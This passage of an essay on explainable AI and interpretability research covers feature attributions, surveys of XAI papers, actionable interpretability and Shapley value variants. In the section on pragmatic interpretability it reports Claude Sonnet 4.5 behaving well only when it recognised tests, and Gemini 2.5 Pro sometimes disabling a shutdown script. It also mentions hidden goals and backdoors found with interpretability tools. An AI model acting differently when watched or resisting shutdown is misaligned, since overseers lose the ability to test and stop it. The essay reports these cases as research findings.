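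*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the same temptation among researchers who study the inside of neural networks. An account of a network that lets people reliably change its behaviour has practical value even if nobody can prove that it reflects the "true" computation. Without discipline, though, researchers use this as an excuse to claim success on easy tests. Poorly designed explanations can also harm people, for example through manipulation and wrong decisions (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025).

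### Who chooses the comparison

The value argument doesn't depend on anyone misunderstanding anything. It applies to explanations that are accurate and clear.

A feature attribution, for example, measures a decision against the average result in a comparison group. The lender's rule ignores the district, so the repayment record gets the whole difference between an applicant's result and that average. The rejected woman scores 0. Half of all applicants are approved, so compared with all of them, her record contributed 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Compared with applicants from District A, where the approval rate is 80%, it contributed −0.8. Compared with applicants from elsewhere, where the rate is 20%, it contributed −0.2. All three numbers are correct, so a lender that wants her record to look unimportant can pick −0.2, and an advocate who wants to show how much it hurt her chances can pick −0.8.

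In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) ask what epistemic values, or standards for good knowledge, are implicit in these methods. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know and whose knowledge others take seriously. They want research on explanations to consider social context, respect what people in subordinate positions are better placed to know, and rely more on interaction. In the lender's case, an applicant whose family was turned away by earlier lenders knows something about the feature "clean record" that the developer may not, but a bar chart of feature importance gives her no way to say it.

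Her knowledge is about the world, so it does not contradict the attribution, but it may change which explanation is worth asking for. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that small technical changes to a method can bring in quite different assumptions about what an explanation is. In mechanistic interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider even the choice of precision measure "value-laden".

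Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, develops the argument most fully. In the paper's example, a company uses a neural network to predict job applicants' performance and rejects Nora, a competent candidate. Kasirzadeh distinguishes six kinds of explanation Nora might receive and argues that judging each one involves assumptions that people can dispute.

| Kind of explanation | What Nora might learn | What people can dispute |
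|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learned only from applicants under 24 | How large and inclusive the data should be, and which errors matter most |
| Representation | The model describes her by age, education, gender and time in earlier jobs | Whether these features are relevant, and whether numbers can capture them |
| Mathematics and optimisation | The developers tuned the model to favour people unlikely to quit | Whether statistics about groups should decide one person's case |
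| Correlation | Certain features tend to go with rejection | Whether anyone may infer a cause |
| Cause or counterfactual | A different value for one feature would have changed the result | Whether it makes sense to imagine changing someone's ethnicity |
| Example | Aron, with a similar CV but longer in his job, got the post | Who counts as similar to Nora |

Kasirzadeh observes that most XAI methods address the features of one case or the way the model reasons, and ignore how the model's designers chose the data and the features. A company can serve its own interests by giving Nora a comparison with another applicant that is clear to her but hides factors closer to the real reasons. Kasirzadeh would also expand the usual list of stakeholders to include people, such as ethicists and social scientists, whose work is to criticise the system's assumptions.

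### Can a true explanation of a bad decision be a good one?

Suppose Nora's gender is one of the features and the explanation for her rejection is that she is female. Kasirzadeh says that when law or ethics gives us reason not to treat gender as relevant to hiring, this is not a good explanation, even if it is true and Nora understands it.

Kim discusses a very similar case and reaches the opposite verdict. A bank's AI system turns down a Black mortgage applicant. The bank then submits ten fake applications with equal qualifications, and the system accepts all five white applicants but only two of the five Black ones. The system had linked African American names to poor neighbourhoods, and poor neighbourhoods to repayment. Kim considers this a good explanation if the applicant can tell that a whiter-sounding name would have helped. He also notes that both sides can now see that the system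 discriminated.

Kim's argument is stronger, since the fault Kasirzadeh finds, the use of gender, is in the system, not the explanation. "She is female" is just what Nora needs to know if she wants to complain. The policy researcher Jessica Newman gives a real case in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. Students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. They were outraged, and protests followed in several cities. They could understand the explanation, and it gave them a reason to reject the system.

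Kasirzadeh's framework is more convincing when the explanation leaves something out. Suppose Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances, most people think this matters for the job, and none of the model's features captures it. An explanation based on those features could be perfectly faithful without mentioning the omission. A defender of separation can rightly reply that why the company chose its features is a different question, with its own true answer. But someone who limits XAI to how a model's inputs, parts and outputs are related has decided which questions the field will answer, and that decision suits the company that chose the inputs better than it suits Nora.

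### Evidence of neglect

These arguments would matter less in practice if researchers routinely worked out what users need after finishing the mathematics. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) looked at what researchers do by examining 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, which they date to 2023 and 2024.

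| What the papers claimed to do | Share |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Define formally what the explanations should achieve | 11% |
| Run a study with users | 11% |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, without judging whether the claims were sound. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. Errors also matter more for rare answers, since an error rate of 12% is as large as the share of papers with user studies. The percentages are averages across six conference meetings, one of which took place in 2025. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The 77% figure is large enough that these problems don't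 undermine it, but the two 11% figures are better read as "not many" than as exact shares.

These papers neglect more than users. Few had the formal objective that defenders of separation ask for, and more than four in ten did not even claim to test faithfulness. Srinivas (2026) recalls in a blog post about the project, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, that the work began with a 2023 workshop on practical uses of XAI, which attracted surprisingly few papers about applications.

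The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. 44.1% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Only 11.8% had evaluated correctness with a user study, while 23.5% had assumed the explanations were correct or had not checked. Yet about three-quarters said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. The sample is small, so each person accounts for almost three percentage points. About 70% of respondents worked in universities, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. The survey shows that experienced users can be pleased with explanations they cannot evaluate, but not how common this is.

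Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that explanations are valuable only if their users can understand and act on them. But they mainly criticize methods that claim to be useful to stakeholders, and they exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding of deep learning. This is a large concession, because someone who studies how a network works, without claiming to help patients or borrowers, can accept their whole argument and continue the research.

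### What people outside machine learning asked for

Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations, most of which used explanations internally to help their engineers. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop held to find out what other people wanted. The 33 participants came from five countries and comprised 15 machine-learning developers, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers.

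At a meeting about users' needs, groups tried to define explainability, and every definition included the setting, the people concerned, the purpose of the interaction and the need to summarise. One policymaker found the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it meant exposing a model's insides without a clear objective. Participants asked for rigorous tests with people, and for developers to involve the groups their systems affect. They also raised fidelity, asking that people learn the limits of post-hoc explanations, since one participant pointed out that nobody knows whether these reflect what goes on in the model.

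Other requests were more specific. A participant from a healthcare organisation said that clinicians need to know how confident a model is, especially about rare diseases, and should ideally decide for themselves when it is safe to rely on it. Another said that officials who check whether farmers comply with rules grow sceptical of a model if they cannot override it in a particular case. Better explanations would not have satisfied these people, because a confidence estimate and the power to override a model are not explanations. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest that users may not need explanations once a model has proved consistently accurate.

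The workshop's example of rental applications supports the value argument. A tool explains to applicants why a landlord turned them down. Brokers and applicants who know how the system works can use the explanation to improve their next application, while participants expected already disadvantaged applicants to stay in a cycle of rejection. The explanations would therefore widen the gap between the two groups even if they were equally accurate for everyone. However, this was a prediction made in discussion, and the professions listed show that nobody attended as a tenant or patient, although lawyers and policymakers spoke about both.

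### Is usefulness only a matter of communication?

A defender of separation can accept nearly all of this and still argue that usefulness is a matter of communication, not truth. On this view, researchers should first establish what is true of the model, and other people can then work out how to tell patients and borrowers about it. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a system that works this way. It stores the evidence about a prediction in a record that later steps cannot alter, then plans and words a message for each audience. The evaluation scores the message's fidelity to the evidence separately from its suitability for the reader.

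So the two judgements can differ. Kim's example of the kindergartner doesn't show otherwise, because the scientific paper was true but badly chosen. Some of the remaining disagreement is about vocabulary. *GFGE* (2026), for example, uses "explanation" only for the communicative part and calls what a person makes of the information "interpretation".

Páez's argument is harder to answer this way, because leaving things out changes an explanation's content and not just its wording. Suppose another lender's model approves everyone with a clean record except those under 21, who make up 4% of that group. "The lender approves anyone with a clean record" is then right for 96% of people with clean records and wrong for the rest. A manager who wants an overview may find it accurate enough, but it is false for a 20-year-old with a clean record who only wants to know about her own case. Rewording the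 sentence cannot fix this, because the explanation has already left out the age rule.

The defender can respond by measuring the error for each group and publishing all the results. The user's purpose doesn't change those numbers, so whether the sentence is correct is still a fact about the model. But someone has to decide which error matters before judging whether the short sentence or a longer one is the better explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues make the same point about completeness, by which they mean covering enough of the model's behaviour for the intended use. An image that correctly highlights a breast lesion may not help a radiologist who had already found it.

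The value argument also doesn't affect which statements are true, since preferring one comparison does not make the others false. But it does show how true statements can mislead. If the woman whom the lender rejected hears that her record lowered her result by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, she may conclude that something else was mostly responsible for the rejection, when nothing else played any part. The number is small because the lender rejects most people outside District A anyway. Naming the comparison group would help, but whether it would help enough depends on how she interprets the statement, which we cannot learn by testing the model. Even someone who cared only that people held true beliefs about the model would have to ask her what she now believed.

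## Separate the questions, then require a use

A middle position is to study the model without moral aims but require a practical result. An analyst examining the lender's model would first find out how it treats repayment records and districts, without asking whether the answer is fair or reassuring. The analyst would then have to show that the finding helped someone do something, such as repair the model, overrule it or stop using it. Nobody states the position in exactly these words, but two papers contain most of it.

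### Starting from a question

Freiesleben and König make their demand at the start of a project. They were frustrated by the misconceptions they kept encountering at XAI workshops and conferences, and they listed eight that had persisted despite years of criticism.

| Misconception | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Explanation methods need no purpose | A method should serve at least one purpose, and its inventors should show how |
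| One technique is best for everything | Auditing, debugging and advising applicants may need different techniques |
| Benchmarks need no ground truth | Researchers should score a method by how well it serves its purpose, or give up benchmarks |
| People should get explanations they find intuitive | Explanations should help people decide whether to trust a model, not push them into trusting it |
| Deep networks happen to learn human concepts | Removing a unit that responds to wings may barely affect how a network classifies birds |
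| Every paper needs human studies | Only some questions about explanations depend on how people react |
| XAI methods can be wrong | Each method describes one aspect of a model, and people read too much into it |
| Probing a model with unrealistic inputs does no harm | Models are unreliable far from their training data, so the results are hard to interpret |

They consider the first misconception the most important. The field has no widely accepted definition of an explanation, so in their view only a purpose can connect a method with the real world. They say researchers who cannot think of anyone their method would help should "trash the technique".

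Two counterfactual explanations can both be true of a model, and which one should be reported depends on the purpose of the person asking. Suppose a bank's model would have approved a woman's loan if she had been ten years younger, or if she had owed 3,000 dollars less. The bank should tell her about the debt if she wants to know how to get a loan next year, since she cannot become younger, but about her age if she suspects age discrimination.

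Freiesleben and König think that a method's purpose also determines how to test it. A debugging method should help developers find bugs. Researchers can compare methods that estimate some property of the model on speed and accuracy, without human volunteers. Freiesleben and König also accept much of the case for separation. They regard what counts as an explanation as a conceptual question, which philosophers and mathematicians can study without users. They see nothing wrong with a paper that only makes an algorithm more efficient, but they object when nobody can say which question the algorithm answers.

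### Ending with a decision

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, demand a use at the end of a project. They think interpretability research has enough methods but lacks a shared way to tell whether the work has succeeded. They call research actionable if it produces insights that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An insight may be a finding about how a model processes its inputs or a method that clarifies its behaviour. An action is a decision that a person would not have made without the insight.

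Research can be more or less actionable on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action. "Could inform safety research" is near the bottom of this scale, and an exact specification with implementation details is at the top. Validation is how much evidence they have that the action helps.

In a 2021 paper at the low end of both scales, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work as a memory, in which patterns in the text call up stored associations. They recommended no action. Other researchers later used the idea to edit particular facts in a model by changing its weights, and tested the edits, which puts their work at the high end of both scales. Also at the high end is a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught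 them to grandmasters. Precise but untested proposals fall in between, such as procedures for verifying scientific models so that people can trust their predictions.

Suppose an auditor finds that the lender's model uses only the repayment record. She lets the lender carry on, as she would have done without examining the model. By the letter of the definition, she took no action, because the finding didn't change her decision. But the examination was still worth doing, because a different finding would have made her stop the lender. A better test is whether the result could have changed her decision.

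Orgad and colleagues see five areas in which knowing why a model behaves as it does should give people an advantage:

- Some problems persist as developers make models larger, including invented facts, bias and the loss of earlier learning.
- Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, requires evidence about goals that a system might conceal.
- Developers could repair one fault without retraining the whole model and risking new ones.
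- They could design new architectures with less trial and error.
- Experts could receive explanations in their own terms, so that a radiologist sees clinical features and not pixels.

The evidence for these hopes is uneven. On architecture, Orgad and colleagues cite Mamba, an alternative to the usual design of language models, whose creators drew on research into how existing models continue patterns from earlier in a text. They admit that targeted repairs are not yet fully practical. Their claim that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability rests on an argument about what other tests would miss, and no experiment yet supports it.

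They also propose different tests for different kinds of decision.

| What people will decide | What researchers should test |
|---|---|
| How to change the model | Whether the method beats ordinary alternatives; whether changing the parts it identifies has the predicted effect; whether the finding holds in other models; whether unrelated abilities survive |
| How to use the model's output | Whether people do their task better; whether they understand the explanation; whether it stays stable when little has changed |
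| How to govern or build future systems | Whether audits and other forms of oversight become feasible, cheaper and clear to non-experts |

The middle position explicitly requires a test of fidelity only for people who change the model. This leaves a gap, because an explanation can be useful without fidelity. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, random highlighting with no fidelity improved users' decisions. Random marks would fail the stability test, but a system that always marked the first noun when the model was right and the first comma when it was wrong could pass every test for people who use the model's outputs. The middle position therefore needs a test of fidelity as well as a demonstrated use.

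### Evidence that understanding goes unused

Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who said the paper was not very actionable. The figure is hard to interpret because one reviewer's complaint was enough for a paper to count, and people who submit to such a workshop presumably try harder than most to be useful. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 citation study, which found that researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas and seldom credit them with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models.

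They blame incentives first. Researchers can publish a new method with no application, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Most methods also require more expertise than outsiders have and access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers and found that user studies were neglected, which fits this account.

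Some work has succeeded, though Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such successes are a small part of the literature. One robotics team estimated how much each training demonstration had helped or hurt its robot's performance, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. In a competition to find backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), people using interpretability tools found 49% of them.

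The most detailed comparison with ordinary methods is less flattering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested ways of steering a language model, which means making it work a chosen concept into its answers. Several interpretability methods look for a direction w in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on. While the model is writing, a researcher replaces each activation h with

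h + αw

where α sets the strength of the push. In the difference-in-means method, w is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that do not. Sparse autoencoders find their directions without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept, and they usually have a language model write labels for the entries.

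Wu and colleagues used two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. They tested two layers of each, with 500 concepts per layer that they took from the labels of published sparse autoencoders. A language model judged every steered answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

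3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5 overall. A zero on any part makes the overall score zero, so garbled sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge get a zero overall.

The researchers compared steering with prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, and with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. They also measured how well each method detects a concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

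| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning through activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

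Sparse autoencoders scored less than a fifth as well as prompting at steering. At detection, even a program that counts words beat them, scoring 0.914. But these results are not a reason to reject interpretability as a whole. Difference in means, one of the simplest interpretability methods, had the best detection score. LoReFT came second at steering, and Orgad and colleagues say interpretability findings inspired the approach behind it.

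The last row of the table shows that detection improved greatly, but steering did not, when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the dictionary entry that best detected each concept. This matters for the separation thesis because a researcher could correctly describe the internal signal that goes with a concept without knowing how to produce the concept, and so still score badly on usefulness.

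Wu and colleagues caution that the poor results partly reflect bad labels on the dictionary entries. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up by matching entries to the tags people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as those on cooking and law, and keeping up to 50 of the best matches per forum. On several forums, sparse autoencoders with these labels steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting.

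This shows that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders, but not that they perform as well as fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not run LoRA on their own labels. Prompting also did better on the forum labels, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have done better on them too. The best 50 matches from a forum are also an easier test than concepts sampled from a long list.

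They also suggest that prompting may be an unfair comparison, since developers train models to follow instructions. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn how much a method reveals about a model, but it doesn't matter to someone who just needs the model to mention baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this, and say steering is less useful in products because it is a kind of "controlled damage". They see its value in research, where changing an entry and watching the output can confirm that the entry's label is right. This is a good test of fidelity, but Orgad and colleagues would not count it as an action because it serves interpretability itself.

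### From taking networks apart to solving tasks

In late 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, which still seemed far out of reach (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now chooses a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence, and then a "proxy task" that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

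They had learned this from their own work on sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on it, measuring how accurately the dictionaries rebuilt a model's activations for a given number of entries. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be. They learned more from trying to use the dictionaries. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on dictionary entries would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that someone has hidden in a model.

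Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release, the rate had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk on the change of course, uses this case to argue for tying research to tasks. This use of interpretability is impressive because it revealed a failure that ordinary testing had missed. However, the 8% was measured on an altered model, and subtracting the direction may have changed other things too.

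The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it involves no interpretability in the usual sense. In one experiment, the Gemini 2.5 Pro model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. Once they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, and they saw no need to examine its internals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda likewise praised probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, as "really simple, really boring" and effective.

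Nanda and colleagues accept a wider range of uses than Orgad and colleagues do. A proxy task can be about understanding itself. For example, in one study they cite, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who had not been told the goal tried to find it. They even accept a falsifiable prediction, provided that the thing being studied matters for safety. This brings them close to people who study fidelity alone, since testing a prediction about a model is also how one checks whether an explanation of it is accurate.

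### The defence of curiosity

At a workshop soon afterwards, the organisers asked the computer scientist David Bau for his opinion of the new approach. His reply, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), gave a history of Venetian glassmaking, because the transformation of the Murano glassworks in the 17th century reminded him of mechanistic interpretability today. In Orgad and colleagues' summary, Bau argues that curiosity should guide the research because nobody knows yet which techniques will lead to useful insights. A reader who replied to Nanda and colleagues similarly asked them to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years.

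Nanda and colleagues concede that the greatest discoveries may come from undirected work, and report that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they expect too many researchers to choose undirected work because they enjoy it. They suggest that researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then look for a task that the findings help with. The Anthropic group that worked on Sonnet 4.5 is less strict about finding such tasks. Its leader, Jack Lindsey, told Nanda's team that he finds them useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

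The disagreement is therefore about when to demand a use and how many people should work without one. Geva's paper on memory layers supports Bau, because it recommended no action and others later found a use for it. DeepMind's team spent months improving a score they could not interpret, which supports Nanda. Nobody knows how often curiosity leads to something useful, since people remember the idea that led to fact editing and forget the ones that led nowhere.

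Orgad and colleagues reply to Bau that they want the field to keep track of uses, not to require one from every paper. Other researchers object that safety is the only use worth pursuing, and that insights which make models more capable could do harm. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader aim that includes both safety and performance, but they leave the worry about harm largely unanswered. Still others doubt that interpretability will ever beat simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues admit that many lines of research lack decisive evidence, but argue that the field is young and that today's models have existed in their current form for only about five years. A talk on the same theme, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, traces interpretability papers back about 40 years, so this argument is stronger for research on large language models than for the field as a whole.

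### Useful to whom?

Usefulness to the people concerned is a real-world normative criterion, even when those people are developers. Someone has to decide which errors are worth fixing, although a developer's aims can look purely technical when expressed as error rates and benchmark scores. A lender that wants fewer defaults may choose differently from an applicant who wants a fair hearing.

Like RED XAI's concern for safety, requiring a use does not undo the separation, because the middle position applies this norm to the research and not to the truth of an explanation. But its supporters cannot claim to have kept values out, since they have chosen one value, utility, without specifying what the utility is for.

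The lender that approves everyone in District A and rejects everyone else learns from an analysis that its model depends entirely on the district. It could switch to repayment records. It could also replace the district with a close proxy, such as the shop where an applicant has a loyalty card, and so keep the same pattern while passing an audit. The lender would have made neither change without the analysis, and could easily check whether either one worked. Orgad and colleagues' definition counts both as actions. They hope that actions will bring better performance, better-judged trust or more safety, but their definition doesn't require any of these.

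Freiesleben and König would object to the second response, because they want the field to dismiss explanations that succeed at a morally questionable purpose. Yet the lender used the same accurate explanation in both cases. The fault lies in what the lender did next. We need a view about fair lending to judge that, and we can't get one from the explanation's accuracy or usefulness.

The middle position partly meets the pragmatic argument. Researchers who claim to help clinicians must show that clinicians understand the explanation and do better work with it, which is much of what Kim and Páez wanted. It does less to meet the value argument. Orgad and colleagues list developers, engineers, experts, end users, policymakers and auditors as audiences, but they do not separately list people like Nora, the rejected job applicant, who never use the model but have to live with its decisions. They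 discuss advice to loan applicants mainly as a concern of a neighbouring field, "actionable explainability". Nora might still benefit if an auditor acted on her behalf. Researchers who follow their checklist identify the audience that will act on a finding, and it would serve her better if they also had to identify who will bear the consequences.

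## Is the explanation about the model or about the world?

Before people act on an explanation, they need to know what it describes, and they may not be able to tell from the name of the method. Shapley values, one of the most widely used kinds of feature attribution, come in two main versions. For the same approval by the same lender, one version attributes none of the decision to the applicant's district and the other attributes 30% of it.

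### Two ways to fill in a blank

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Researchers apply the rule to a model by treating its input features as the team. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output.

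With two features there are two possible orders. Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in S. The credit for feature 1 is then

φ1 = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The first bracket is what feature 1 adds when it comes first, and the second is what it adds when feature 2 is already known. Swapping 1 and 2 gives the formula for feature 2.

An approved applicant with a clean repayment record lives in District A. The lender's rule gives her an output of 1, and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to share out. We would expect an output of 0.5 if we knew nothing about her, and 1 if we knew her record, whether or not we also knew her district. The two versions differ only in v(2), the output to expect when we know her district but not her record.

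Marginal Shapley values fill in the missing record by drawing from all applicants. Half of them have clean records, so v(2) is 0.5. Conditional Shapley values draw only from applicants who also live in District A. 80% of those applicants have clean records, so v(2) is 0.8.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(record) | 1 | 1 |
| v(district) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| v(record, district) | 1 | 1 |
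| Credit for the record | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.35 |
| Credit for the district | ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15 |

Marginal values measure how the output responds when we change the rule's inputs. Changing the district doesn't affect the output, so the district gets no credit. It does get some credit under conditional values, which measure how much learning a fact changes what we should expect the lender to decide. Someone who hears only that the applicant lives in District A should raise their estimate of her chance of approval from 50% to 80%.

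Neither calculation uses information about who repays. Conditional values describe the lender's decisions in a particular population. They don't explain why borrowers default, so they are not yet a world explanation. If half the people in each district had clean records, the conditional values would be 0.5 and 0, the same as the marginal ones, even though the lender's rule had not changed.

### True to the model or true to the data

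By 2020 each version had its critics. Conditional values can credit a feature that the model never uses, as they do with the district. This breaks a condition called Dummy, under which a feature gets zero if changing it never changes the output. Marginal values combine one person's features with another's, which can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of loan repayments. The model's output for such a person may mean very little.

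Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on what someone wants to learn. They recommend marginal values, which are "true to the model", for learning how a particular model behaves, and conditional values, which are "true to the data", for learning about the process that produced the data.

Their example of an explanation about the model comes from lending. They trained a weighted-sum model to predict defaults on loans from the site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, one by one, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. But no other ranking could have lowered it more, because in a weighted sum a feature's marginal value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the prediction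 moves when that feature is reset. The experiment also doesn't show that applicants could make these changes, or that they would be more likely to repay if they did.

Chen and colleagues' example of explaining the data is a search for genes. They took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 of the 1,000 genes and adding noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which keeps a few features and tends to drop others that carry similar information. A gene the model dropped might still be one of the 40, so it helps to spread credit among genes that are active together. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one.

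But they also got a similar result by replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over related genes, and using marginal values. Fitting the new model took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. A researcher who cares about the genes rather than a particular model may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation. Both rankings provide only candidates for further tests, since a gene can receive conditional credit just because it is active alongside a real cause.

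Chen and colleagues also show that conditional values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Their model predicted deaths among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of features in the explanation, it received credit and the other features' shares shrank, although the model had no access to it. So the credit each feature gets depends partly on which features the analyst lists.

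Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common software uses marginal values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, says that conditional values have become standard. Someone who finds a "SHAP value" in a report may therefore not know whether it is marginal or conditional. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent of one another. They argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct until someone has chosen the assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions.

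### Why the features go together

Neither version accounts for why clean records are more common in District A. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts salaries from age, education and seniority. Education can lead to more senior jobs, but marginal values hold a person's education fixed and draw their seniority from everyone, as if education had no effect on seniority.

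*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces the question "What should we expect when we learn that someone lives in District A?" with "What should we expect if we moved someone there?" For the lender, the answer depends on facts that are not in the table of applicants, so the same rule and table can produce different values. Suppose living in the district improves people's records, perhaps because its employers pay on time. A random applicant who moved there would then have an 80% chance of a clean record, and the causal values would be 0.35 for the record and 0.15 for the district, like the conditional ones. Suppose instead that family wealth explains both where people live and whether they repay. Moving people would then not affect their records, and the causal values would be 0.5 for the record and 0 for the district, like the marginal ones.

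In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) follow the philosopher David Lewis in treating an explanation as information about an event's causal history. For any set of features, they compare what actually happened to a particular person with what would have happened if those features had taken the values of a randomly chosen person, while everything else about the case stayed the same. They then divide the effects among the features using Shapley's rule.

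Suppose District A does help some people keep clean records. If the approved applicant would have had a clean record anywhere, her record gets 0.5 and her district gets 0. If she would have had one only in District A, each gets 0.25, because she would lose the approval half the time whether she were given a random person's address, a random person's record, or both. But nobody can look up what her record would have been in another district. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that data rarely determine the full causal story, and some of their results are ranges rather than single numbers.

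Lee and colleagues set three requirements for a causal attribution. A feature must get zero if, given what we have observed, it could not have affected the outcome. It must get a non-zero value whenever some other method that meets the first requirement would identify it as a cause. An unusual cause must get more credit than a normal one, just as we blame a forest fire on lightning and not on oxygen. They prove that their counterfactual Shapley values meet all three requirements, although the second holds only "almost surely", so rare exceptions are possible.

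One experiment compared two programs that read coloured digits. Colour and digit usually went together, except that every zero was white. One program received the colours, and the other received only grey versions of the images. Conditional values were identical for the two programs, so they did not show that one ignored colour. Values based on intervening did show this, but they also gave colour a nonzero value when the colour-sensitive program read a white zero, where changing the hue does nothing. Counterfactual values for colour were 0 for the grey program and a range that included 0 for the white digits.

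This is an advantage, but a range that includes zero shows only that colour may have had no effect. Lee and colleagues also knew the causal structure of the images, while a hospital or lender would have to justify its causal assumptions about its patients or applicants. Still, Lee and colleagues' work shows that besides being "true to the model" or "true to the data", an explanation can describe how the world and the model together produced one person's result. This requires more knowledge of the world than a model-world explanation does, but no view about what is fair.

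### The weight of the crate

A different problem arises when a model needs a feature that has nothing to do with what it predicts. Suppose a model has to work out how much fruit is in a crate. Its inputs are x1, the weight of the full crate, and x2, the weight of the same crate when empty. If z is the weight of the fruit and d is the weight of the crate, then

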